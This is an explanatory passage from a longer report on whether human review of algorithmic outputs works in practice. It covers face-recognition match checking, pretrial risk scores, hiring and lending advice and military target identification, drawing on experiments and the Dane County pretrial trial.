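Suppose a reviewer expects four times as much blame for wrongly overriding a match as for wrongly approving one. If they wanted only to avoid blame, they would approve any match that had at least a 20% chance of being right. Targets can have a similar effect. Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward people for accepting outputs quickly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that where an organisation measures how many cases its staff process, overriding should not harm their careers.

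*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines who takes the blame after an automated system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had little control over the system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained out of the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator for a crucial water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps that the automatic system had started. Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission also found systemic problems at the plant, but wrote that without human failures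 the accident would have been minor.

The operators' override was a mistake of the kind that *f* measures. But they made it because of their instruments, whose designers received much less of the blame. Someone who knows that story might well hesitate to override a machine, even with good reason.

Operators do not always take the blame. Elish contrasts Three Mile Island with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Newspapers blamed the Therac-25's computer because technicians could not see that the machine had malfunctioned, and because months of investigation had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the press reported the case.

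Police use of face recognition only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office shifts responsibility away from the people who built and supplied the system when it holds individual officers solely liable for treating a result as probable cause. However, detectives usually have much more control than the Three Mile Island operators did. They can request records, call the suspect's employer or decline to seek a warrant, so they deserve at least some of the blame for a wrongful arrest, though the person arrested suffers the worst consequences.

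### What a person can add

A reviewer who has facts that the software lacks can be a much better check than this arithmetic implies. In the invented face searches, the second reviewer could ignore the photographs and find out where each approved candidate was on the day of the crime. If this cleared half of the 248 innocent people and none of the offenders, 27% of the remaining approvals would be wrong, compared with 40% after a second look at the photographs by someone who knew of the first approval.

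People outside policing sometimes review algorithmic recommendations well. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, a minority of judges in one study made better decisions than the algorithm recommended. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites research by De-Arteaga and colleagues in which staff were less likely to follow a risk score that the system had displayed incorrectly, even though an override needed a supervisor's approval. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) also cites cases in which operators caught a system's errors, but describes the overall research as mixed.

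Review can also help before the reviewer sees anything. An officer who has to justify a search to a supervisor may not bother to submit a blurred image of half a face. In the formula, this deterrence lowers *e*. With the reviewer who raised a 5% error rate to 5.85%, deterrence would have to lower the algorithm's error rate to about 3.5% to bring the error rate after review back to 5%.

A second look could also make officers less careful, because they expect someone else to catch their mistakes. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found a risk that two people formally responsible for oversight would each leave it to the other. Ben Green, a researcher quoted in *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), argues that requiring human oversight can even legitimise flawed tools.

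### What needs measuring

An agency cannot tell from the override rate whether review works, even if it knows how often its tool is wrong. In the 5.85% example, the reviewer overrides 4.85% of all outputs. Another reviewer could override the same share by catching 97% of the errors and never rejecting a correct output, leaving a final error rate of 0.15%. To tell these reviewers apart, the agency needs to know which outputs were wrong.

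It also needs to measure *e*, *h* and *f* under working conditions. Edakoth and colleagues used good photographs and did not show volunteers the software's decision, while a police reviewer often has a poor image and knows that the software has suggested a match. A test of two reviewers should record how often they miss the same errors, since their separate accuracy rates cannot show how much the second reviewer adds. To detect deterrence or carelessness, an agency would have to compare the quality of searches before and after it introduced the review.

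Measuring *f* is especially hard in police work. Detectives have little reason to investigate a candidate whom a reviewer has rejected, so if that person was the offender, they may never find out.

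## Experiments on people who check a machine's face matches

In an experiment, unlike in most investigations, researchers know who is in every photograph, so they can count both the machine's errors that reviewers catch and the correct answers they overturn. Many experiments use volunteers and good photographs, but several have tested people who compare faces for a living.

### How well people match strangers' faces

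People are usually very good at matching photographs of someone they know. With strangers, the average person gets 10% to 30% of pairs wrong on standard tests, as Carragher, Sturman and Hancock report in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (2024).

Daily practice at matching faces does not reliably improve accuracy. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, asked passport officers to compare people standing in front of them with photographs on ID cards. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. They were no more accurate than a comparison group of students. Some officers were very accurate, but accuracy was unrelated to length of experience.

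### Choosing from a candidate list

The experiment closest to a police search also used passport photographs. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues ran real application photographs through commercial software, which returned the eight most similar faces from a database of more than a million. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-scoring face with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or answer that the applicant was not in the list.

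The 24 passport staff, who checked about 60 such lists a day at work, were right 48.1% of the time, and the 48 untrained participants 47.6%. Someone who answered "not there" to every list would have scored 50%. Seven specialist examiners were right 69.1% of the time. They overlooked the applicant as often as the others did, but they were less likely to pick the wrong person, the mistake that can lead to a wrongful arrest.

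The test was hard partly because the two photographs of an adult applicant were nearly ten years apart on average. But ageing cannot explain the errors on lists that did not contain the applicant. The researchers attributed these errors to the convincing lookalikes that software finds in a large database. In an earlier experiment with same-day photographs and no database search, people made errors on 30% of ten-face line-ups.

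Participants did slightly better on non-white applicants (52.3%) than on white ones (48.1%), contrary to the usual finding that people struggle more with faces of another ethnicity. About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software may have had fewer close lookalikes to choose from for non-white applicants, though White and colleagues were not certain of this explanation. If it is right, people checking matches from American mugshot databases, where Black people are over-represented, could do worse on Black faces than on white ones.

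### What a stated verdict does to a reviewer

Participants in the passport experiment knew that software had chosen the faces, but the software gave no verdict on any of them. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* reports an experiment on how a verdict affects people's judgments. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin analysed answers from 343 volunteers, who had judged 12 pairs of faces on paper, on a scale from "absolutely certain these are different people" to "absolutely certain this is the same person". Some volunteers saw only the faces, while others also saw a label beside each pair, supposedly the decision of a computer or of another person. For any given pair, half of the volunteers who saw labels were shown "same person" and the other half "different people", so the labels contained no useful information.

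| Label beside the pair | Different people judged to be the same | Same person judged to be the same |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |

False matches were about 50% more common when a pair of faces was labelled "same person" than when it was labelled "different people". The volunteers' ability to tell matching pairs from non-matching ones did not measurably change, but the label changed how much resemblance they required before answering "same". A reviewer could therefore look at both faces carefully and still be swayed by the label.

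Labels had the same effect whether they were attributed to a person or a computer, although 18% of the volunteers asked about other people said they distrusted people's ability to identify faces, while 8% of those asked about computers said they distrusted computers' ability. In a police search, the software shows the reviewer faces it rated as similar, which works somewhat like putting a "same person" label on every candidate.

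Related experiments found similar results. Fysh and Bindemann's *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018) found that wrong labels lowered accuracy even when participants were told to ignore them. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, by Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), found that an algorithm's decision had more influence when the faces were masked, as the attacker's was in the St. Louis case. More recently, Hua and colleagues found that time pressure made people rely more on a system's answer.

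### Why people fell short of the system helping them

A real system is right far more often than Howard's labels, so following it should usually help. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, tested this in five online experiments with about 600 people. Each person judged 84 pairs of faces alone and then another 84 with a simulated system's verdict on the screen, unless they were in a control group. Carragher and Hancock based the system on a real algorithm that had judged every pair correctly, so they added the errors themselves. In most of the experiments, they placed these errors on the pairs that had been hardest for the algorithm.

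| Simulated system | System alone | People alone | People with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a verdict only | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Gives a verdict and a similarity score | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| Participants know its accuracy | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| Participants do not know its accuracy | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| Wrong only on pairs that people find easy | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
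| Wrong only on pairs that people find hard | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |
| Barely better than chance, and participants know it | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |

The accurate systems made people better at the task, but on average people using a system did worse than that system alone. In the first row, the system was wrong on two of the 84 pairs, and the people using it were wrong on about 14. They must therefore have overturned at least about 12 of its 82 correct answers, or 14%. Catching both of its errors would not have made up for that. The participants knew that the system was right 97.6% of the time. Adding a similarity score to the verdict made no significant difference.

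The fifth row is the most troubling for anyone who relies on human oversight. Police and border agencies keep a person in the process partly to catch obvious mistakes. Here the system erred only on pairs that at least about nine in ten people had judged correctly without help, but participants became less accurate on those pairs when the system gave the wrong answer.

However, people did not blindly follow a system that was right only 54.8% of the time. It had no significant effect on their accuracy, even in a version of the experiment where they did not know how inaccurate it was.

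Later work has mostly confirmed these results. Carragher and colleagues gave 160 people a system that was right 95% of the time, and on average they were again less accurate than the system, although a few reached 100%. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* describes a test with real output from an accurate system, in which only a tenth of the pairs showed different people. No participant was as accurate as the system, and seeing a verdict alone made them more likely to answer "match".

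In the 2024 experiment, people who trusted automation more also improved more. That makes sense when the machine is right 95% of the time. In a police search where the offender is not in the database, the same trust would lead a reviewer to approve a match to an innocent person.

### Combining independent ratings

People and software did better together in an experiment reported in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018). The researchers chose 20 very difficult pairs of photographs and asked five groups to rate each pair from −3 (strong support for different people) to +3 (strong support for the same person). Students rated the pairs in one session. The other groups had three months, and forensic specialists could use their own laboratory tools.

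The researchers measured accuracy as the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that someone gives a higher rating to a randomly chosen matching pair than to a randomly chosen non-matching one, counting ties as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Who rated the pairs | People | Median AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 |
| Facial reviewers, trained for quicker comparisons | 30 | 0.87 |
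| Super-recognisers, people with unusual natural ability | 13 | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 |
| Best algorithm, from 2017 | – | 0.96 |
| One examiner averaged with that algorithm | 57 | 1.00 |

The researchers produced the last row by converting the algorithm's similarity scores to the range of the human ratings and averaging the algorithm's score with an examiner's rating for each pair. This was more accurate than averaging two examiners' ratings, probably because people and software make somewhat different mistakes. Adding the scores of a 2015 algorithm, which was only as good as the students, did not make an examiner's ratings more accurate.

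This is consistent with Carragher and Hancock, because the examiners never saw the algorithm's answer. Suppose the algorithm rates two strangers +2, and an examiner working alone rates them −3. The average is −0.5, which correctly favours the answer "different people". If the examiner had seen the algorithm's rating first and moved one step towards it, the average would be zero, which favours neither answer.

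Averaging also gives each opinion a fixed weight, whereas Carragher and Hancock's participants had the final say and many gave their own opinion too much weight. Their participants were also members of the public who took about 18 minutes, while the other experiment used trained examiners who had months to work. Comparing the two experiments therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from independence alone.

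In a newer analysis, *Unlocking the power of partnership*, Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) combined an algorithm's scores with the ratings of 73 people, including 27 forensic examiners. Averaging the two helped when the person's accuracy (AUC) was within about 0.092 of the algorithm's. For an algorithm with an AUC of 0.947, people with an AUC as low as about 0.855 could still improve the result, but most people below that made it worse. The best approach was to average the ratings of people inside that range with the algorithm's scores and otherwise use the algorithm alone. The researchers found the cut-off in the same data they used to test the approach, so the exact figure may not hold elsewhere.

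By this measure, Carragher and Hancock's average volunteer might not have improved on the system's accuracy even by judging the faces independently. If judgements of similarity follow bell curves, that volunteer had an AUC of about 0.88, while the system in the first row of their results had one above 0.99. The gap of about 0.12 is slightly too wide for the volunteer's judgement to help. As algorithms improve, fewer people will be close enough to them in accuracy to add anything by comparing the same two photographs.

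### Examiners and super-recognisers

Some police forces now recruit super-recognisers to compare faces. Ramon and Vowels (2026), in *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement*, used data from across the Berlin police force of about 18,000 officers. Officers whom laboratory tests had identified as super-recognisers did better as a group on a difficult matching test made from authentic police material. Before this, the evidence that super-recognisers help in police work came from one small study, mostly of civilians. *Selecting police super-recognisers* also confirmed super-recognisers' ability on difficult tests, including the candidate list task that passport staff had found hard.

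However, people who match faces accurately can work in different ways. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* compares several groups on an extremely challenging test from the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes. Forensic laboratories scored 97.4%, individual examiners 91.0%, super-recognisers 88.0%, algorithms 87.6% and novices 76.2%. Laboratories often have more than one examiner review a comparison, which may help explain their lead. Super-recognisers decided quickly and confidently and leaned towards "same person", while examiners worked slowly and did not lean that way. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, similarly found that super-recognisers' ratings clustered at high confidence, while examiners used the whole scale.

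A tendency to answer "same person" is a problem in someone whose job is to reject lookalikes, though it may not always lead to serious errors. In the 2018 test by Phillips and colleagues, examiners said with high confidence that two different people were the same on 0.9% of the non-matching pairs, and super-recognisers did so about as rarely. However, each specialist group included at least one person who scored below the median student, so a job title does not guarantee skill.

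### Why benchmark scores do not settle grainy footage

Much of the older evidence involves outdated software. In tests that NIST published in 2014, leading algorithms searched 1.6 million mugshots and put the right face among the top ten in 80% to 97% of searches. NIST later found that the software became 20 times better at finding a matching photograph between 2014 and 2018. By 2024, according to Carragher and colleagues, many of the top algorithms in NIST's published results exceeded 99.9% accuracy on standardised databases of high-quality images.

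Those scores are a poor guide to performance on grainy footage, where blur, shadow and a steep angle can cause a system to rate two images of the same man as no more similar than images of two strangers. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* notes that even the best systems have difficulty with low-quality or badly lit images.

Earlier research cited by White and colleagues found that examiners outperformed untrained people most clearly when they had high-quality images and more time to look. A poor image can therefore make both the software and the reviewer less accurate.

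### From the laboratory to a police search

Carragher and Hancock paid their participants £2.50 each, and a participant's mistake could not send anyone to jail. An officer who knows that an arrest may follow could take more care, but may also be under pressure to solve the case. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* raises the possibility that this pressure, the seriousness of the crime and colleagues' earlier decisions could bias super-recognisers. The researchers believed that nobody had tested this before.

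The experiments also leave out all evidence except the faces, so their error rates do not measure how often whole investigations go wrong. The rates are more relevant to cases like Kimberlee Williams's, in which detectives relied on comparing photographs.

The order in which candidates appear on the screen may also affect reviewers' decisions. The passport experiment shuffled the faces, but Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026) report in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* that Italian police see them ranked by similarity. Reviewers may take the first face to be the software's answer even if it has no label.

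Perhaps the largest difference is how often the list contains the right person. The applicant appeared in half of the passport lists, whereas one estimate cited by White and colleagues puts fraudulent passport applications at one in 400. According to Carragher and Hancock, participants in the passport research found the applicant in about 45% of the lists that included them and wrongly picked somebody in about 55% of the lists that did not. At those rates, at least 55% of all picks would be wrong if half of the lists contained the right person, and at least 92% if only a tenth did. Reviewers might pick less often if they knew that most lists did not contain the right person.

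## Experiments on people who check scores and recommendations

Unlike a face match, which is already right or wrong when someone checks it, a risk score or hiring recommendation predicts something that has not happened yet, so a reviewer cannot find the error by examining it more closely. These predictions also tend to be less accurate, which leaves people who review risk scores with many errors to catch. *Man and machine* cites a systematic review of six tools that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend or miss court before trial. Their AUC ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, compared with 0.96 for the best face recognition algorithm in the 2018 test by Phillips and colleagues.

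### Whether the person helps the algorithm or the algorithm helps the person

Experiments on algorithmic advice often mix two questions: whether the advice makes people more accurate, and whether people with the final say are more accurate than the algorithm alone. The answers can differ. In Carragher and Hancock's research, help from accurate systems improved people's face matching, but people with that help still did worse than the systems alone.

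An agency considering a new tool for its staff should ask whether the tool improves their decisions. A legislator who requires human review as a safeguard assumes that people improve on the algorithm, which is harder to show.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in a meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, a small but statistically significant loss. The combination did better than people alone.

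The losses came in tasks that involved making decisions, while those that involved creating something, such as a piece of writing, tended to show gains. The combination of person and AI tended to outperform either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, but adding a person usually lowered performance when the AI was more accurate.

Wilson and colleagues infer from this that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes, but that does not follow. Suppose people are 75% accurate alone and 78% accurate with the help of a system that is itself 70% accurate. If the system's accuracy then rises to 95% and theirs rises to 88%, the meta-analysis would count the combination as a loss rather than a gain, because it now does worse than the system alone. Yet the people using the system make about half as many mistakes as before. The case for letting them overrule it is weaker, since the system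 would make fewer mistakes without them.

### Early experiments on risk scores

In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), one of the first such experiments on criminal risk scores, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people recruited online to estimate the risk of releasing defendants before trial. Participants who saw an algorithm's score made better estimates than those who did not, but worse ones than the algorithm alone, and they could not judge their own accuracy or the algorithm's. Seeing the score also raised their estimates more for Black defendants and lowered them more for white defendants. This disparity came from how people used the score, so testing the algorithm alone would not have revealed it.

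Advice had less influence in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (2019), by Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi. The participants, also laypeople, predicted whether defendants would reoffend, and seeing an algorithm's prediction changed their answers only slightly. They did not follow the advice more when they were told after each case what the defendant had done, or when they were paid for accuracy, but they did when they were paid to follow it. An agency that rewards staff for agreeing with its software could therefore get more agreement without improving their judgement.

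Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, had people judge defendants in mock criminal cases with support from a supposed AI system. Some saw the system's answer before judging the case and others saw it afterwards. Wrong answers made people less accurate, particularly when they saw the answer first, as reviewers of risk scores usually do.

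### Correcting an algorithm's estimate

Sometimes a reviewer can adjust a score rather than only accept or reject it. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested this with 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students. Participants predicted the percentile ranks of American high school students in a national maths test from nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject and family background. They could get an estimate from a statistical model or from another person, and they knew that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. One group had to submit the estimate unchanged, while the other could adjust it freely.

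| | Estimate submitted unchanged | Estimate open to adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the algorithm over the other person | 66% | 73% |
| Average error, in percentiles | 17.4 | 18.0 |
| Confidence in the predictions, out of 100 | 41 | 48 |

The chance to adjust the estimate made the algorithm more popular and its users more confident. But their predictions were slightly worse, by 0.6 percentiles, whereas a safeguard should improve them.

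Participants changed 63% of the estimates, so they were not rubber-stamping, but they could not tell which ones needed changing. Sele and Chugunova classed the least accurate quarter of the estimates, those at least 26 percentiles from the truth, as large errors. Participants adjusted 60% of these and 64% of the others. When they adjusted an estimate with a large error, they moved it by 9.6 percentiles on average, compared with 11.3 for the rest. The gap between 60% and 64% is small, but people who could recognise bad estimates would have changed far more of the bad ones.

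This is probably because participants had only the nine facts the model had already used. The model's worst errors were probably about students who had done much better or worse than their profiles suggested, so the profiles made the wrong estimates look reasonable.

### Hiring and lending with fair and discriminatory advice

Most of these participants were students or members of the public, but the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment, which examined whether human oversight prevents discrimination when an algorithm gives biased advice, and whether fair advice makes biased people fairer.

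The researchers first needed applicants whose performance they knew. In February 2023, 528 people in the two countries spent five minutes adding up numbers. Each also received a loan of 100 units of experimental money, invested it in a project that returned 300, and chose how much to repay.

The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would solve the most sums or repay the most. The models used age, education, income and an "interview" score from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. One version, which the researchers call generic, also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The fair version left out both.

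That summer, each professional looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose one person from each pair to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how well one of the people they chose had performed. About a third of the professionals got no advice, a third got the fair version and a third got the generic one. The researchers told those who got advice which version it was, and warned those with the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

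The professionals mostly ignored the advice. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair version of the AI than the discriminatory one. The table gives the average performance of the applicants they chose and of the applicants the AI recommended.

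| Task and advice | Applicants chosen | Applicants recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Lending, no advice (units repaid) | 109.1 | – |
| Lending, fair AI | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Lending, generic AI | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Hiring, no advice (sums solved) | 59.1 | – |
| Hiring, fair AI | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| Hiring, generic AI | 59.9 | 64.8 |

Without advice, the professionals did no better than if they had chosen at random. Neither version of the AI improved their choices, and in this experiment they did worse than the algorithm. The table also shows that leaving out gender and nationality for fairness made the recommendations less profitable, though still better than the professionals' own choices.

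Professionals who ignored discriminatory advice could still discriminate, because they had biases of their own. Without advice, they favoured women and Germans. The fair AI removed the preference for women, but German professionals still favoured German applicants. The generic AI moved choices further against Italians.

The generic AI's effect on gender bias is less clear. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports that the AI turned the preference for women into discrimination against them. The detailed results in the longer report, however, show a weaker preference for women overall and a bias against women among male professionals.

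Advice that people mostly ignore can still change outcomes. People would choose the recommended applicant 55% of the time if they followed the advice in one case out of ten and ignored it in the other nine. If the advice always disfavors the same group, that small influence adds up over thousands of decisions.

The Commission's summaries of the study give different impressions. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) reports that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while its *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that they were "just as likely" to follow the advice whether or not it was fair. Both are accurate, but someone who read only the 2025 summary could easily conclude that the professionals had rubber-stamped the advice, when they had mostly disregarded it.

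The professionals had little insight into their own behaviour. Those who had used the generic AI rated it just as fair as the others rated the fair AI, although the researchers had explained the difference. How much the professionals said they had relied on the AI was unrelated to how often they had followed it. An agency may therefore learn very little by asking its reviewers whether they defer to the software.

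### What the professionals said in interviews

The 13 professionals whom the researchers interviewed afterwards generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and some would have accepted a discriminatory recommendation if it suited the company's strategy. "A bank is there to make money, not to help people," one banker said. Reviewers like these would be unreliable at correcting an algorithm's bias when that bias was profitable.

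The reviewers also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. Several believed that they could weigh how an applicant's characteristics fitted together, while the AI merely added them up. Gaudeul and colleagues think their display encouraged this mistake by explaining each recommendation as a column of pluses and minuses. They cite research suggesting that people are the ones who tend to add characteristics up. The explanations may therefore have given reviewers a bad reason to overrule the AI.

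The task was only loosely like real hiring or lending. Age and income are weak predictors of how fast someone can do sums, and a recruiter's usual skills, such as questioning a candidate, were no use. The professionals may have ignored the advice because they doubted that anyone could make such predictions. They might also take more care over a real hiring decision than over a choice worth a few euros.

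The professionals weighed an algorithm's advice against their own opinion, while the Swiss participants in Sele and Chugunova's experiment chose between an algorithm's estimate and a stranger's. People tend to discount anyone's advice when they already have an opinion, which may explain why the professionals were reluctant even though the Swiss participants preferred the algorithm.

### Following advice that fits what people already think

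*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that tested for automation bias and found none. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert.

In the second experiment, with 904 people, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The researchers call this selective adherence. They did not find this pattern in their third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. They suggest that officials had become more alert to discrimination after a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm when investigating families who claimed childcare benefits.

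Police officers tended to follow AI recommendations that matched their professional intuition, according to research by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen that Gaudeul and colleagues cite. This selectivity differs from general deference, but it could be just as harmful in an investigation. A detective who already suspected someone would accept a match or a score that pointed to that person and look for faults in one that pointed elsewhere. The detective's override rate might look healthy, but the overrides would protect only people the detective did not suspect.

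### Cadets, targets and algorithm aversion

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to trust one's own judgement over an algorithm's advice, even when the algorithm is more reliable. It can be as dangerous as automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

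Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Each person classified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile, with seven or ten seconds to look at each. In most rounds they then received advice from a supposed algorithm or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right.

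Cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of cases and the public in 11.6%. A summary table in the same paper gives higher rates, 14% and 23%, but a similar ratio. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively as when testing was still under way, but the public switched at almost the same rate in both cases. Cadets were also less than half as likely as the public to follow the algorithm when it was wrong, according to Defense One (2026).

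The researchers think West Point's training may explain the difference, though they cannot prove it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. In practice rounds without advice, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly. The public identified 52%, barely better than chance, so they had good reason to listen to advice. Timing may also explain some of the difference, because the public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time far more people had seen a chatbot make a mistake.

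Another military experiment, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), found algorithm aversion to be the larger problem. It used a close replica of an AI system that helps armed forces choose targets. The summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reports strong aversion, especially when a strike risked high collateral damage, and less when the system explained its recommendations. If people become more sceptical as the stakes rise, low-stakes experiments could exaggerate how readily a detective would defer to an algorithm before an arrest. The comparison is uncertain, though, because collateral damage is visible in a targeting decision, whereas a detective who believes the match is right may not think of the arrest as risky.

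### What short experiments miss

The hiring and banking professionals made 12 choices each, the Swiss participants 20 and the cadets 10. The passport staff whom White and colleagues tested checked about 60 candidate lists in a working day. Reviewers may use a system for years, and their behaviour can change as they get used to it. They may stop checking a system that is usually right, or start ignoring one that raises too many false alarms. They may also learn what mistakes it tends to make and get better at catching them.

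*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them in medicine. Only 51 dealt with the possibility that people's behaviour would change with repeated use.

They propose measuring four effects. The immediate effect is the difference the tool makes the first time someone uses it. The habituation effect is the difference between the results of people who have used the tool all along and those of people using it for the first time. The global effect compares people who have always had the tool with people who have never had it, so

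*global effect* = *immediate effect* + *habituation effect*

The skilling effect is the difference between people who have grown used to the tool and people who never had it, when both work without it.

Suppose reviewers make errors in 20% of cases without a tool, 12% on their first day with it, and 17% after a year of relying on it. The immediate effect is a fall of eight percentage points, the habituation effect is a rise of five, and the global effect is a fall of three. If the tool then breaks down and the same reviewers make errors in 24% of cases, the skilling effect is a rise of four points compared with colleagues who never used the tool. A one-day experiment would measure only the immediate effect.

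Running the trial for longer does not necessarily solve this. Many trials give a reviewer the tool in a random selection of cases and withhold it in the rest. If using the tool has weakened the reviewer's own judgement, they will also do worse on the cases without it, and the comparison will make the tool look better than it is. Wang and Baiocchi would instead randomly assign some reviewers to have the tool throughout, some never to have it, and the rest to start or stop using it on different dates. But having so many groups makes the estimates less precise, which would be a problem for a small police department.

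More accurate software could worsen habituation. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Few experiments last long enough to show how reviewers respond when a system they have trusted for months makes a mistake.

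## What happened when judges and caseworkers received algorithmic advice

American courts and child protection agencies have used risk scores for years, so researchers can study how professionals treat algorithmic advice when their decisions may send someone to jail or start an investigation of a family. These professionals often overrule the software. *Man and machine* concludes that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that there is little evidence on when overrides improve or worsen those decisions.

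### The outcomes that nobody sees

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the case is over. The judge may accept a signed promise to return to court, or set cash bail, a sum the defendant must deposit to get out. Risk scores estimate how likely the defendant is to miss court or commit another crime.

A judge can make two kinds of mistake: releasing someone who then commits a crime, and setting bail for someone who would have caused no trouble. Only the first shows up in the records. Once a judge sets bail, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done without it, so the judge's decision determines which outcomes researchers can see. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

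Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants and sets bail for the other 30, and police later arrest 14 of the 70 again. The records of the released defendants would look the same whether three or 25 of the other 30 would have offended if released. But the judge would have set bail unnecessarily for 27 people in the first case and only five in the second.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show that a randomised trial can still reveal whether a score changes the number of mistakes. If chance decides which cases come with a score, then about the same share of defendants in each group would behave well if released. The judge either releases these people, which is correct, or sets bail for them, which is unnecessary. Nobody knows how large the share is, but because it is the same in both groups, every extra correct release in one group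 means one fewer unnecessary bail. Therefore

*change in mistakes* = *change in harmful releases* − *change in correct releases*

Court records contain both terms on the right.

### The Dane County trial

The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, is a pretrial risk score that dozens of US jurisdictions give to judges. It uses a defendant's age and criminal history, but not race or gender. It rates the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime from 1 to 6, and flags some defendants as at risk of committing a violent crime. A local formula then turns these ratings into a recommendation.

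Dane County, Wisconsin, ran the first randomised trial of such a score with real judges from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and staff calculated the PSA for all of them. The judge received a printout with the ratings, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them only if the case number was even. Prosecutors could not see the next number, so they could not steer a case into either group.

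In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. Defence lawyers sometimes described the defendant's job and family, and prosecutors sometimes added details about the arrest. The judge could therefore know much that the PSA left out.

The published results cover 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. The judge's decision matched the recommendation 75.5% of the time when the judge saw the printout, compared with 69.9% when the judge did not. The printout therefore had some influence, but the judge still overrode the advice in about a quarter of the cases that included it. Most of these overrides were lenient. The judge rejected 48% of the recommendations for cash bail and only 11% of those for release.

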